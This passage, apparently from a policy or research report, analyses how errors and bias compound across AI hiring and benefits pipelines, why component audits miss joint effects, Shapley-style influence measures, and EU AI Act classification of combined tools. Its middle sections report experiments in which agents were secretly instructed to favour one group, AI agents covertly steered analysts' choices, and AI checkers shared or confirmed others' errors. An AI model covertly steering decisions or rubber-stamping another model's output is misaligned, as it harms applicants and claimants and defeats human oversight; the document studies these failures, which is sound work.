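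Li and colleagues call this bias, though they measured how lopsided the choice became. Their prompts also forced a choice and told agents to consider age, race and gender, which no employer should do. The visa example is still instructive. The agents treated the three applicants about equally until the researchers added a sentence saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first agent then favoured the youngest applicant, and the later ones treated its reasoning as confirmation.

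The results may differ because Jamshidi's agents could recognise some claims as unsupported, whereas no fact could settle which of Li's three people deserved priority. Li's later agents would then have relied mainly on the earlier agent's opinion. Many hiring decisions resemble Li's case, since nothing in a file proves that one good candidate is better than another.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three different models debate decisions about credit and income, and compared each group's gender bias with that of its models alone. By most measures, the typical group was slightly less biased, but in extreme cases bias grew up to tenfold. In one group, each model alone was about 11 percentage points more accurate for one gender than for the other, and debate widened the gap to more than 13.

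Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a system's bias from the bias of its parts. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The income test used 488 people, so as few as six changed decisions could have produced the tenfold increase in the gap. That increase could also be small in absolute terms if the original gap was close to zero.

Some errors seem predictable from the parts, if the parts are tested in the right way. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to mistakes in their inputs, and used this to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of multi-agent system. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. They tested the method on knowledge and reasoning questions, so it may not work for bias. But the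 result suggests that the recommender's vendor could usefully feed it profiles with planted mistakes and doubtful phrases, and see which of these change its recommendations.

### Checks that share the same flaw

A second component is a good check on the first only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with pipelines that predicted whether students would pass a course. They secretly instructed some agents to favour female students in borderline cases, then measured how much this changed the gap between the predicted failure rates for men and women.

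In a two-agent pipeline built on Gemini 3, giving only the predicting agent a biased instruction shifted the gap by 48 percentage points. Adding an ordinary statistical model, and a judge agent that decided whenever the two predictions disagreed, reduced the shift to 8 points. Across all five language models tested, the average reduction was 74%. But when every agent, including the judge, received the biased instruction, the shift with Gemini 3 rose back to 37 points.

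Wu and colleagues say that the combined effect of biased agents can exceed the sum of their separate effects. In the three-agent pipeline for mathematics students, this happened with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 but not with the other three models. A single Gemini 3 agent with the biased instruction also produced a shift of 39 points, so the full pipeline was no worse than one biased agent and had only lost most of the protection the judge had provided.

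The secret instruction is a *common-cause error*, which reaches several components from one shared source, such as a summary they all read or the language model they run on. For example, a German applicant's résumé might list two years of "Elternzeit" (parental leave). If the model mistakes this for an employer's name, the summariser will report a job that never existed. A checking tool that runs on the same model could read the original résumé and still confirm the mistake. Checks that always fail on the same people add nothing, as the earlier calculation with three screening steps showed.

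A second look by the same model can still help. DeepSeek-chat refuted most false assurances when it had to check them, although it had let many of them pass during the audit. Rechecking works when the model overlooked something, but is unlikely to help when the model misunderstands what it reads.

There are other reasons to doubt that AI tools will correct one another. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites research showing that models favour outputs from their own model family. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that an AI judge choosing the best of several AI judgments was about as biased as a single judge. More capable models may not help either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent.

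There is only weak evidence that using models from different companies solves the problem. When Li and colleagues mixed two models, the preferences still hardened, at a rate between those of the two models alone. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated did 2 points better. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions. Wu's statistical model was probably a better check because it worked from student data and couldn't read the secret instruction. It would still have errors of its own, for instance if past results were unfair to some students.

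None of these experiments measured how often two hiring tools misjudge the same applicants. An employer could find out by running both on a set of résumés that experts had already assessed.

### What separate audits miss

In their paper on cascading effects, Neumann and Singh argue that the two usual kinds of audit miss interactions between components. One kind measures a model's abilities, such as answering questions, and the other changes one component while holding the rest fixed. Neither can show what happens to an output after other companies' tools have shortened, filtered or reformatted it.

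Audits of a finished application cover the combined result but mostly treat the system as a black box. An auditor might find that candidates with unclear dates do badly without learning that a yes-or-no field is the reason. The auditor can also miss components that run only under certain conditions. Auditing gets harder when AI agents choose their own tools mid-task, because the auditor may never see the same chain twice.

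The paper doesn't measure how often audits miss something, and its case against application audits is weaker than its case against model audits. In a fixed pipeline like the hiring example, an auditor who sent enough test applicants through every step could detect unequal results whatever their cause. Repairing the pipeline would be harder. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites research finding that the best AI methods identified the agent responsible for a failure only 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts spent more than 30 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

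Those experts had the full logs. Neumann and Singh point out that in practice, each organisation usually sees only the components it manages. Suppose the summariser and the recommender come from different vendors that rent the same language model from a third company. The summariser's vendor never learns what happened to the word "possible". The recommender's vendor may have tested its product on profiles that people wrote. The model company processes both requests but has no reason to know that they concern the same applicant. The employer sees the profile and the recommendation but may not know that one model produced both. Only the employer can send a test applicant through every step, but it would need the vendors' logs to find out where an error began.

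## Calculating the combined influence of several components

The joint influence of several components is often far from the sum of their individual influences, and it can be higher or lower.

### Individual and joint influence

Let *n* be the number of cases and *S* the set of components whose outputs a tester replaces with reference outputs before running the other steps again. The influence of *S* is:

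I(*S*) = number of cases whose outcome changes ÷ *n*

This is individual influence when *S* contains one component and joint influence when it contains several.

For hiring, it makes more sense to treat each job, rather than each applicant, as a case and ask whether it would go to someone else. Only 5 of the 1,000 applicants at the invented company get a job, so even a completely different set of hires would change the outcome for only 10 applicants, or 1%.

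Suppose the company replaces the ranker's list with a random order. Each of the five people it hired then has a one in six chance of being in the top 100, so on average at least 83% of the jobs would go to someone else. If the reference is instead the keyword score the company used before, and its top 100 shares 80 people with the ranker's, the result is lower. If the five hires are typical of the ranker's 100, one of them would be missing from the keyword score's top 100, and the ranker's influence is at least 20%.

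Both figures are correct. The 20% measures what changed when the company bought the ranker, and the 83% measures how much depends on the order of the list. A vendor could therefore make its tool look less influential by comparing it with a reference that closely resembles it. In the trial where AI agents secretly favoured one option, reversing an agent's preference moved analysts' choices by 72 percentage points. Replacing it with a coin flip would have moved them by only about 36 points, because the coin would have matched the agent's preference half the time.

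Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester should first run the unchanged pipeline twice and count how many outcomes differ.

With random references, the filter's influence is at least 40% and the answer scorer's at least 70%. Adding these to the ranker's 83% gives 193%, which is impossible for a share. If the company replaces all three outputs, each of its original hires has a 3% chance of still reaching the manager (0.6 × 1/6 × 0.3), so the joint influence is at least 97%. The sum is too high because it counts the same job more than once when more than one tool would have removed the person who got it.

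A joint influence of 97% does not by itself show that the AI components are decisive, because recruiters using a keyword score would have about the same influence by this measure. Almost any method of picking 30 people out of 1,000 gives very different results from a random draw.

### When changing one component changes nothing

The sum of individual influences can also be far lower than the joint influence. Suppose a benefits official follows the majority recommendation of three AI tools. All three tools read the same AI summary of the claim, and they always agree. If a tester reverses one recommendation, the other two still form a majority and the decision stays the same, so each tool has an individual influence of 0. Reversing all three changes every decision, so their joint influence is 1. Replacing the summary with one that leads all three tools to the opposite recommendation also changes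 every decision, so the summary has an individual influence of 1.

Each of the three vendors could truthfully report that its tool never made a difference. Testing the tools in pairs would reveal their combined influence, because reversing two of the three recommendations changes the majority. With five tools that always agree, a tester would have to reverse three at once.

Each tool's influence also depends on the decision rule. Suppose the official pays only if all three tools recommend paying. When all three recommend paying a claim, reversing any one of them leads to a refusal, so each has an influence of 1 on that claim and the sum is 3. When all three recommend against paying, reversing any one still leads to a refusal, so each has an influence of 0, and the official could truthfully tell the claimant that no single tool cost her the money.

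*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result about AI agents' capabilities. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together if it requires something from each. For example, one tool might hold applicants' postcodes and another the ethnic make-up of every postcode. Both would be needed to guess an applicant's ethnicity. A risk diagram that only links capabilities in pairs can't represent this, because neither capability leads to the forbidden one without the other. The paper's deliberately minimal counterexample proves that checking components separately can't guarantee a safe system, but not that dangerous combinations are common.

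### Small gaps at every stage

Suppose 1,600 men and 1,600 women apply for jobs and go through four selection stages. Each stage passes 50% of the men who reach it and 45% of the women, so women pass each stage at 0.9 times the men's rate.

| After stage | Men left | Women left | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 720 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 400 | 324 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 200 | 146 | 0.73 |
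| 4 | 100 | 66 | 0.66 |

Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Each stage in the table meets this guideline, since women pass at 0.9 times the men's rate, but the combined ratio falls below four-fifths at the third stage (0.9³ = 0.729) and drops to 0.656 after the fourth. For four equal stages to meet the guideline together, women would have to pass each one at a rate at least about 0.946 times the men's.

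Under the guidelines, an employer first checks the total selection process for adverse impact and examines the components only if it finds one. If the total process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't pursue a single component, with exceptions such as height requirements that courts have found irrelevant to the job. The mistake arises when each vendor applies the four-fifths test to its own product and nobody applies it to the whole process.

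The EEOC is about to withdraw these guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, proved a general version of the calculation for two stages. They used a standard called *equal opportunity*, under which qualified people in every group have the same chance of success. A qualified person's chance of being hired is her chance of getting an interview multiplied by her chance of being hired once she has one. The ratios between groups therefore multiply too:

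overall ratio = ratio at the interview stage × ratio at the hiring stage

Bower and colleagues considered employers who boost a disadvantaged group's chances, but the same algebra applies when a stage lowers them. One stage can also cancel out another. In their example, a company has 100 applicants, 10 of whom belong to a minority, and it interviews 20 and hires 2. Tripling the minority's relative chances at either the interview or the hiring stage raises the expected number of minority hires to 0.5. If the other stage cuts those chances to a third, the expected number returns to 0.2, in proportion to the minority's share of the applicants. But a later stage can choose only among the applicants who remain, so if just one minority applicant gets an interview, the company can't hire two.

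The result assumes that both stages are fair to people who are good at the job, which many pipelines would violate. A résumé screener, for example, may only be fair to people with good résumés. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants who would do the job well, but 80 in the first group and 40 in the second have good résumés, perhaps because fewer people in the second group had help writing them. The screener passes everyone with a good résumé, and the company hires half of the good workers it interviews. Each stage treats the groups equally by the criterion it uses, but the company hires 40 good workers from the first group and 20 from the second. *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes a similar mismatch in recommender systems, where the step that retrieves items may have different objectives from the step that serves them to users.

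Multiplying ratios gives the same answer in any order, but order may matter for AI components that react to one another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that the outputs of systems built from language models can vary dramatically when the same models run in a different order. It also warns of systems that meet a fairness measure by no longer performing their task. For instance, a pipeline that rejects everyone has equal selection rates for all groups.

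### Equal treatment in isolation

If every stage passes both groups at the same rate, the ratio of their pass rates is 1 at each stage, so it is also 1 across the whole pipeline. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis et al., 2019) proves this for both equal selection rates and equal opportunity. The rates must be equal among the people who reach each stage, but a vendor that tests its tool before selling it will usually have to use a general population instead.

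*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example in which everyone in group B has a 75% chance of a favourable decision. In group A, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of group B succeed at least once, compared with only 87.5% of group A.

Applicants in a pipeline have to pass every stage, which reverses the advantage. If four such tools run in a row, about 53% of group A and 32% of group B pass them all. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.6, well below four-fifths, although each tool would have a ratio of 1 if tested on all applicants. After the first stage, most of the remaining applicants in group A are people who always pass. The second tool therefore passes 83% of the group A applicants it receives, compared with 75% of those from group B.

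Dwork and Ilvento mainly study *individual fairness*, under which similar people should have similar chances. If *D* measures how different two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of success may differ by at most *D*. Suppose two students differ by 0.1, and every college gives one a 30% chance of admission and the other 20%. The 10-point gap at each college is the most the standard allows. If both students apply to two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 51% and 36%, a gap of 15 points. The gap is about 16 points with five colleges and only about 1 point with twenty. Dwork and Ilvento also identify a case in which adding a fair college keeps the whole system fair. In that case, the existing colleges are fair together and give every student at least a 50% chance of an offer, and the new college also gives every student at least a 50% chance.

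In a series of filters, the chances of passing multiply instead. If one candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of two filters and another has an 80% chance, their overall chances are 81% and 64%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 17. If their chances at each filter are 20% and 10%, their overall chances are 4% and 1%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, but the weaker candidate's chance falls from half of the other's to a quarter. A regulator that measures differences and one that measures ratios could therefore disagree about whether the second filter made the disparity worse.

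Fair tools can also interfere with one another when they compete for the same case. Dwork and Ilvento's example is online advertising, but a benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose one tool sends claims to a fraud check, another sends claims to a fast track, and the fraud check has priority. Two claimants qualify for the fast track. One has a 50% chance of a fraud check because her income varies a lot, and the other has a 10% chance. That difference may be justified, but it leaves them with 50% and 90% chances of fast treatment, although the fast-track tool treated them identically.

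Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of separate components can't safely establish whether the whole system is fair. Their theorems show that violations are possible, but not that they are typical. Individual fairness also requires an agreed measure of how similar two people are, which few employers have.

### When later stages react to who is left

Comparing candidates with one another adds another problem. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies processes where a person's result depends on who else gets through. Suppose the invented company split its 30 finalists into five groups of six and asked a different manager to hire the best person in each. Every manager could be completely fair within her group. But if the tool that made the groups always put one candidate with the strongest finalist, that candidate would never be hired, while an equally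 good candidate in a weak group would always get a job.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the resulting unfairness can be as large as the scale allows, even with only two stages that are each fair. A company might put members of a minority on teams with an experienced mentor, then unintentionally disadvantage them by promoting the best performer on each team. To prevent this, they propose ensuring that similar people face similar mixes of competitors. The designer of the first stage then needs to know only what kinds of rule the second might use. Their guarantee assumes that the company doesn't pick a new rule after seeing who is in the group.

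Testing the whole pipeline would catch most of these problems, but it can miss some. Suppose two similar people each have a 10% chance of being hired, after which one would certainly be promoted and the other never would. Their overall chances of promotion are 10% and 0%, a gap that may look tolerable, but it grows to 100 percentage points once both are hired.

A decider can also turn a small gap between two groups into the total exclusion of one. *Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) describes a company that gives applicants a cheap test before an expensive interview. Suppose that, among people who pass the test, 52% of one group and 50% of the other are qualified. If the company has plenty of applicants, it saves money by interviewing only the first group. An audit of the test would find a gap of two percentage points, but nobody in the second group would get an interview.

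Blum and colleagues study what a company loses by giving qualified people in every group the same chance of an interview. They prove that the company can meet this rule at every stage and still reach the highest share of qualified interviewees possible under the rule. This may no longer hold if the company also cares about how many applicants it needs, and the best way to use one test may then depend on all the others. In their model, each stage considers only the latest test and the applicant's group. If the company can't use group membership, it may have to ignore the tests altogether to meet the rule. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) shows that if tests are less reliable for one of two equally skilled groups, using identical tests and rules for both leads to more mistaken hires from that group, so its hires lose their jobs more often.

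In experiments on three standard datasets, Emelianov and colleagues found that a process that only had to be fair at the end selected up to 1.6 times as many good candidates as one that had to be fair at every stage. They describe this as a 60% loss of precision, but it works out at 37.5%. Their model limits how many people each stage may pass and lets later stages use everything learned so far, which may explain why their result differs from Blum's.

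Some of the processes that produced fair final results were very unfair partway through. An auditor who rated their stages separately would have overestimated the unfairness of the final result. Still, people rejected at an unfair first stage gain nothing when a later stage favours other members of their group.

### Shared and separate errors

The earlier calculation with three screening steps showed that the combined effect depends on whether errors overlap. The table gives the full range of outcomes for four filters that each wrongly drop 5% of good candidates, and for two reviewers who each miss 10% of the errors in a set of files. If the filters' errors are independent, the four together drop 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of good candidates.

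| | Each component alone | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidates lost by four filters | 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 20% |
| Errors missed by two checks | 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The extremes in the table come from errors that overlap completely or not at all. Overlap reduces the number of good candidates lost, because a candidate drops out if any filter wrongly rejects it. It also lets more errors through, since an error is caught unless every check misses it. Running a whole pipeline on one language model could therefore save some good candidates but let more mistakes through.

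Even slight overlap weakens a pair of checks considerably. If each check misses a share *p* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

share that both miss = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two checks each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in 1% of cases. A correlation of 0.11 between their errors doubles that share to 2%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. Customers can't work out this correlation from a vendor's accuracy figures, because it depends on which other check they use.

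When filters make the same errors, each employer loses fewer good candidates, but more people are shut out of every job. Imagine that three employers use the same four filters and a good candidate applies to all three. If every error is independent, each employer has an 18.5% chance of screening her out, and the chance that all three reject her is about 0.6% (0.185³). If the filters always drop the same people, the chance that all three reject her rises to 5%. About eight times as many good candidates are then shut out of all three jobs, and none of the employers would see this in its own records.

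Bias and correlation also interact. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025) derives a formula for the relative selection rates of two groups when evaluators are biased and only partly agree. Depending on where a system starts, its designer may be able to reach a given level of fairness by reducing the bias, changing how closely the evaluators agree, or both.

Two shortcuts for estimating a pipeline's error rate follow from these bounds. The first is to use the error rate of the worst component, which never overestimates the share of good candidates that filters lose and never underestimates the share of errors that checks miss. The second is to add the components' error rates, which never underestimates either share but can overestimate both. For four filters with independent error rates of 5%, the sum is nearly right (20% instead of 18.5%), but for two independent checks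 that each miss 10% of errors, it is twenty times too high (20% instead of 1%).

Both shortcuts assume that the components' error rates stay the same inside the pipeline. Those rates will change if a reviewer checks less carefully because she knows someone else will check after her, or if a tool receives inputs unlike those in its tests. Neither shortcut works for influence. At the benefits office with three agreeing tools, the highest individual influence and the sum are both 0, while the joint influence is 1.

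### Dividing joint influence among components

Some methods for estimating risk add components together anyway. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) approximates the risk of an AI system as the sum of the risks from its data, hardware and models. Banerjee and Raju don't claim that these sources are independent, and their method assigns the effects of any interaction to one source or another. This is a reasonable way to divide up the risk of a whole system, because the analyst chooses the parts to fit the total. But rating the parts separately and adding them up would not necessarily give the total.

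The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players, offers a principled way to divide joint influence. The tester replaces the components' outputs one after another, notes how much the joint influence changes at each replacement, and repeats this for every possible order. A component's value is its average contribution:

φ(*i*) = average over all orders of [I(components before *i*, together with *i*) − I(components before *i*)]

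The values always add up to the joint influence of all the components. For the three agreeing tools at the benefits office, the second replacement changes the decision in every order. Each tool is replaced second in a third of the orders, so each gets a value of 1/3. For the hiring company, with random references and the minimum figures above, the filter gets 17 percentage points, the ranker 45 and the answer scorer 35, for a total of 97.

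These shares are more informative than individual influences of 0, but they could still mislead a regulator. If a law applied only to tools with an influence above 50%, it would cover none of the three hiring tools, even though together they almost entirely determine the outcome. Dividing the total into more shares makes each share smaller, however large the total is.

The result also depends on how the pipeline is divided into components. If two of the three tools at the benefits office came from one vendor as a single product, replacing that product would change every decision, so its value would be 1. The remaining tool's value would drop from 1/3 to 0, even though it works the same way as before. If the shared summary is instead counted as a fourth component alongside the three separate tools, the summary gets 1/2 and each tool gets 1/6. One could argue that the summary deserves all the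 credit or blame, since the three tools only repeated its content. The Shapley value does not account for this because it treats every order of replacement alike, even though the summary always comes first in the pipeline.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses values of this type to divide the measured unfairness of a classifier, first by gender and then by ethnicity. Its stages are steps in the calculation rather than in a decision process, so it doesn't solve these problems for pipelines.

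The number of combinations to test is another obstacle. Five components have 32 possible combinations of real and reference outputs, and twenty have more than a million. Software can rerun a ranker thousands of times, but the pipeline also includes the hiring manager, who would have to decide the same case up to 32 times, each time as if she had never seen it before.

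## How the EU AI Act classifies components and combined systems

Under the EU AI Act, a provider classifies a tool by what it is for and what kind of task it performs, without having to calculate its influence. A *provider* is the company or public body that develops a tool, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. Classifying a tool this way takes much less work than rerunning a pipeline to measure influence, and it can identify high-risk tools that the measurement would miss. At the benefits office with three recommenders that always agreed, each had an individual influence of 0, but each would still be high-risk because it evaluates a claim and recommends an outcome. The approach is harder to apply to tools that prepare a case without recommending anything, such as transcribers and summarisers.

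### Listed uses and exemptions

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, public benefits, law enforcement and migration, but only particular uses within each. For example, it lists evaluating whether someone qualifies for a benefit, but according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, it doesn't cover working out which office should handle the application, because that involves no judgement about eligibility.

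Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (European Commission, *Article 6*). A system qualifies for this exemption if it meets any of four conditions. The examples in the table follow the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
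| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| (b) Improving the result of finished human work | Pointing out a contradiction in a written decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Suggesting an outcome for a live claim |
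| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Finding general legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommending whether to grant a claim |

The line between sorting and judging is quite strict. In paragraph 93 of the draft, the European Commission describes a tool for visa files that scans documents, puts them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. That tool could be exempt, but if it also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", it would no longer count as procedural, even if it removed nothing and recommended nothing. This fits the evidence on rankings, because a busy official can use the labels to decide what to read first.

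Paragraphs 103 to 108 cover preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking documents. These must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The European Commission treats the task's role in the process and its proximity to the final human decision as decisive. A tool that supplies general background can be preparatory, but one that evaluates the particular case or recommends an outcome is not.

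A step's distance from the human decision-maker is a questionable guide to whether it passes the test. The invented company's eligibility filter is the step furthest from the hiring manager, yet it removes 400 people whom no later step will reconsider. The filter would fail the test anyway because it evaluates applicants, but a provider that relied on distance alone could get the answer badly wrong.

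### What material influence means

Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, explains material influence. As the European Commission summarises it, a system has no material influence if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of human or automated decision-making.

Almost no useful tool would pass the test if it were taken literally. Even a perfect AI transcript of an interview affects the outcome if the official would otherwise have forgotten half of what the claimant said. The test makes more sense with a baseline. A perfect AI transcript would not change the outcome compared with a careful human one. But neither the recital nor the draft specifies a baseline, or how many outcomes a tool may change before its influence becomes material.

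In practice, whether a tool is exempt depends mainly on the four conditions. The European Commission says that providers should interpret them narrowly and in light of material influence, but that there is no separate assessment of whether a tool poses a significant risk. So a vendor couldn't exempt its ranker by showing that it changes only 1% of outcomes, and the vendor of a summariser doesn't have to measure how many outcomes its summaries change.

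Having a human make the decision doesn't lower a tool's class, but under paragraph 71 of the draft, human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that the tool only improves work a human has already finished.

### Profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition for exemption. *Profiling* means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The definition comes from the GDPR, whose separate rule on automated decisions uses a different test.

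Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for unusual recruitment decisions. The tool could be exempt as pattern detection, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Profiling therefore counts even when the people profiled aren't the applicants.

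In the invented hiring pipeline, only the summariser might qualify for an exemption. The filter, ranker, answer scorer and recommender cannot, because they all evaluate applicants, and predicting how well someone would do a job is a standard case of profiling. The summariser would be profiling too if its vendor designed it to describe each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. If the vendor designed it to be neutral and it distorted a reference by mistake, its classification would probably stay the same, because profiling depends on the objective of the processing.

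Rating these tools separately would therefore classify nearly all of them correctly. How tools combine matters more when every tool in the set could be exempt by itself.

### Self-assessment and registration

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before selling a tool or putting it to use, the provider must record its purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why it doesn't perform profiling. The provider must also register the tool in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can check the classification, order corrections and penalise a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid the high-risk rules.

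The European Commission encourages buyers to look up exempted tools in the database, but they won't learn much there. The older wording in Statewatch's *Annex II* required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The current version, the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, drops this requirement, though the provider still has to state the tool's purpose and name the condition it relies on.

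*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the summary. Lawmakers wanted to cut costs, and they noted that providers must still write the full assessment and that national authorities can request it. That is reasonable for a tool that works alone, but a buyer who wants to connect the tool to something else needs more information. The reasons for an exemption often include assumptions about how people will use the tool, and the buyer needs to know those assumptions first.

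The entry for an exempted tool also doesn't have to mention other tools. Providers of high-risk systems must describe the components and functions their system supports, but the shorter form for exempted tools doesn't require this. If an authority bought three exempted tools and used them on the same claims, the database would contain three unrelated entries.

### When several tools count as one system

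Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would treat a configuration of several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or "joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". If that single system serves a use in Annex III, it is high-risk, even if some of its modules would be exempt alone. Paragraph 90 repeats this as a limit on the exemptions, but it cites paragraph 72, which is about something else.

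The phrase "joint outputs" is close in meaning to "joint influence" as used in the previous sections. The European Commission has therefore accepted, at least in a draft, that several outputs that look harmless can be harmful in combination.

Under paragraph 76 of the draft, a function linked to a high-risk system can remain exempt if it is strictly procedural or preparatory, is "genuinely separable" from that system, and does not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case". The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out. The draft doesn't define "separable" or "feed".

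The combination rule also covers AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Agents are difficult to classify because they can choose their tools mid-task. Before selling an agent, the provider would have to consider every combination of tools the agent could assemble, or restrict which tools it can use. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, by Hacker and Holweg, addresses the wider question of how to regulate agents.

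### Three tools from three vendors

Suppose a public authority decides claims for home care, and an official interviews each claimant. The authority buys three AI tools from three vendors. One transcribes the interview, one summarises the transcript and the claimant's medical reports, and one searches for relevant law. None of them recommends an outcome. The draft contains a similar example for each tool.

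| Tool | Similar example in the draft | Why it could be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | A tool that converts interviews with benefit applicants into text and summarises them | The official is present and can check the result |
| Summariser | A tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits | It only summarises, and the official must review the relevant information in the reports |
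| Legal search tool | A tool that supplies references to legal provisions and internal guidelines | It gives general information and doesn't evaluate the case |

Each vendor could therefore exempt its product in good faith. Suppose a claimant says, "I can wash myself, but most mornings my hands don't work and my daughter does it." The transcriber records this correctly, but the summariser shortens it to "Can wash herself; daughter sometimes helps." The official searches for the rules on people who can wash themselves, the search tool correctly finds them, and the claimant gets a lower level of care than she needs.

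In this case the summariser had a material influence by itself, since an accurate summary would have led to a different search and probably a different decision. The European Commission's case for exempting it depends heavily on the assumption that the official reviews the source. If she does, she will see "most mornings" and the error won't matter. But a provider isn't supposed to obtain an exemption just by requiring human involvement.

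Combining the tools makes it less safe to assume that a careful official will check each output against something reliable. In a busy office, one official might hold the interview and another decide the claim. The second official would use the transcript to check the summary, but she can't check the transcript from memory because she wasn't at the interview. The search results may also reassure her because they fit the summary. Each vendor's documents would still describe an official who reliably checks that vendor's output.

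Whether paragraph 75 treats the three tools together depends on how the authority sets them up. If the official opens them in separate windows and types her own searches, they are hard to describe as parts of a more complex AI system, because only she connects them. Their joint outputs arguably still influence the decision, but the paragraph seems to require a larger system as well.

If the transcript goes automatically to the summariser, those two tools look much more like one configuration. If software also sends the summary to the search tool and shows the official a single page with the facts and the matching rules, the argument for treating all three as one configuration is strong. The search tool's job would then change to taking the facts of a claim and returning the rules that fit them. The European Commission classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal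 questions about a particular person's claim, and this use of the search tool is similar.

Oddly, this means that the official with three windows and the official with one page might read the same words and make the same decisions, but only the second set-up would clearly be high-risk.

### What "separable" and "feed outputs" could mean

Whether a tool is separable should depend on whether the rest of the process would treat the claim the same way without that tool's particular output. The home-care summariser fails this test because the official's search depended on the summary's wording. All three tools are commercially separable, since the authority bought them separately and could replace any of them next year. But if that were enough, a company could avoid the combination rule by buying every module from a different vendor.

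The phrase "feed outputs" is harder to apply. The transcriber feeds the summariser, so if the summary influences the case, a literal reading would make the transcriber part of the high-risk system. But that reading would also include a scanner that turns paper forms into text, which the European Commission lists as potentially exempt.

A sensible reading would distinguish tools that pass on material from tools that select or interpret it. The transcriber would then fall outside the high-risk category as long as it records everything, while the summariser would fall within it because it selects what to leave out. But a transcriber that writes "can" when a claimant says "can't" could determine the outcome of a claim, and it may make this error more often for people with certain accents. Its classification would not reflect that risk, though the provider of the combined system would still have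 a good reason to test for it.

Even with a clear boundary, someone would have to judge whether the joint influence is material. Suppose the authority decides 200 old claims again, replacing the tools' outputs with careful human work. After allowing for officials who would have changed their minds anyway, it finds that replacing only the transcripts changes 4 outcomes (2%), replacing only the summaries changes 10 (5%), replacing only the search results changes 2 (1%), and replacing all three changes 24 (12%). The authority could reasonably call 12% material, but neither the Act nor the draft gives it a way to decide whether 3% is too.

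### Who becomes the provider

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks and document how it works. None of the three vendors built the combined system, so these duties might fall on the authority that assembled it.

The European Commission's draft lists three ways a buyer can take on a provider's duties under Article 25(1). The buyer can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify a high-risk system, or change the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An authority that bought a general office summariser and used it to assess benefit claims could fall under the third.

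The home-care authority fits it less easily, because the vendors already sell their tools for benefits work and the authority uses each one for its stated purpose. One would have to argue that connecting the tools changed the purpose of at least one of them. That argument is plausible for the search tool once it starts receiving the facts of individual claims, but less so for the transcriber.

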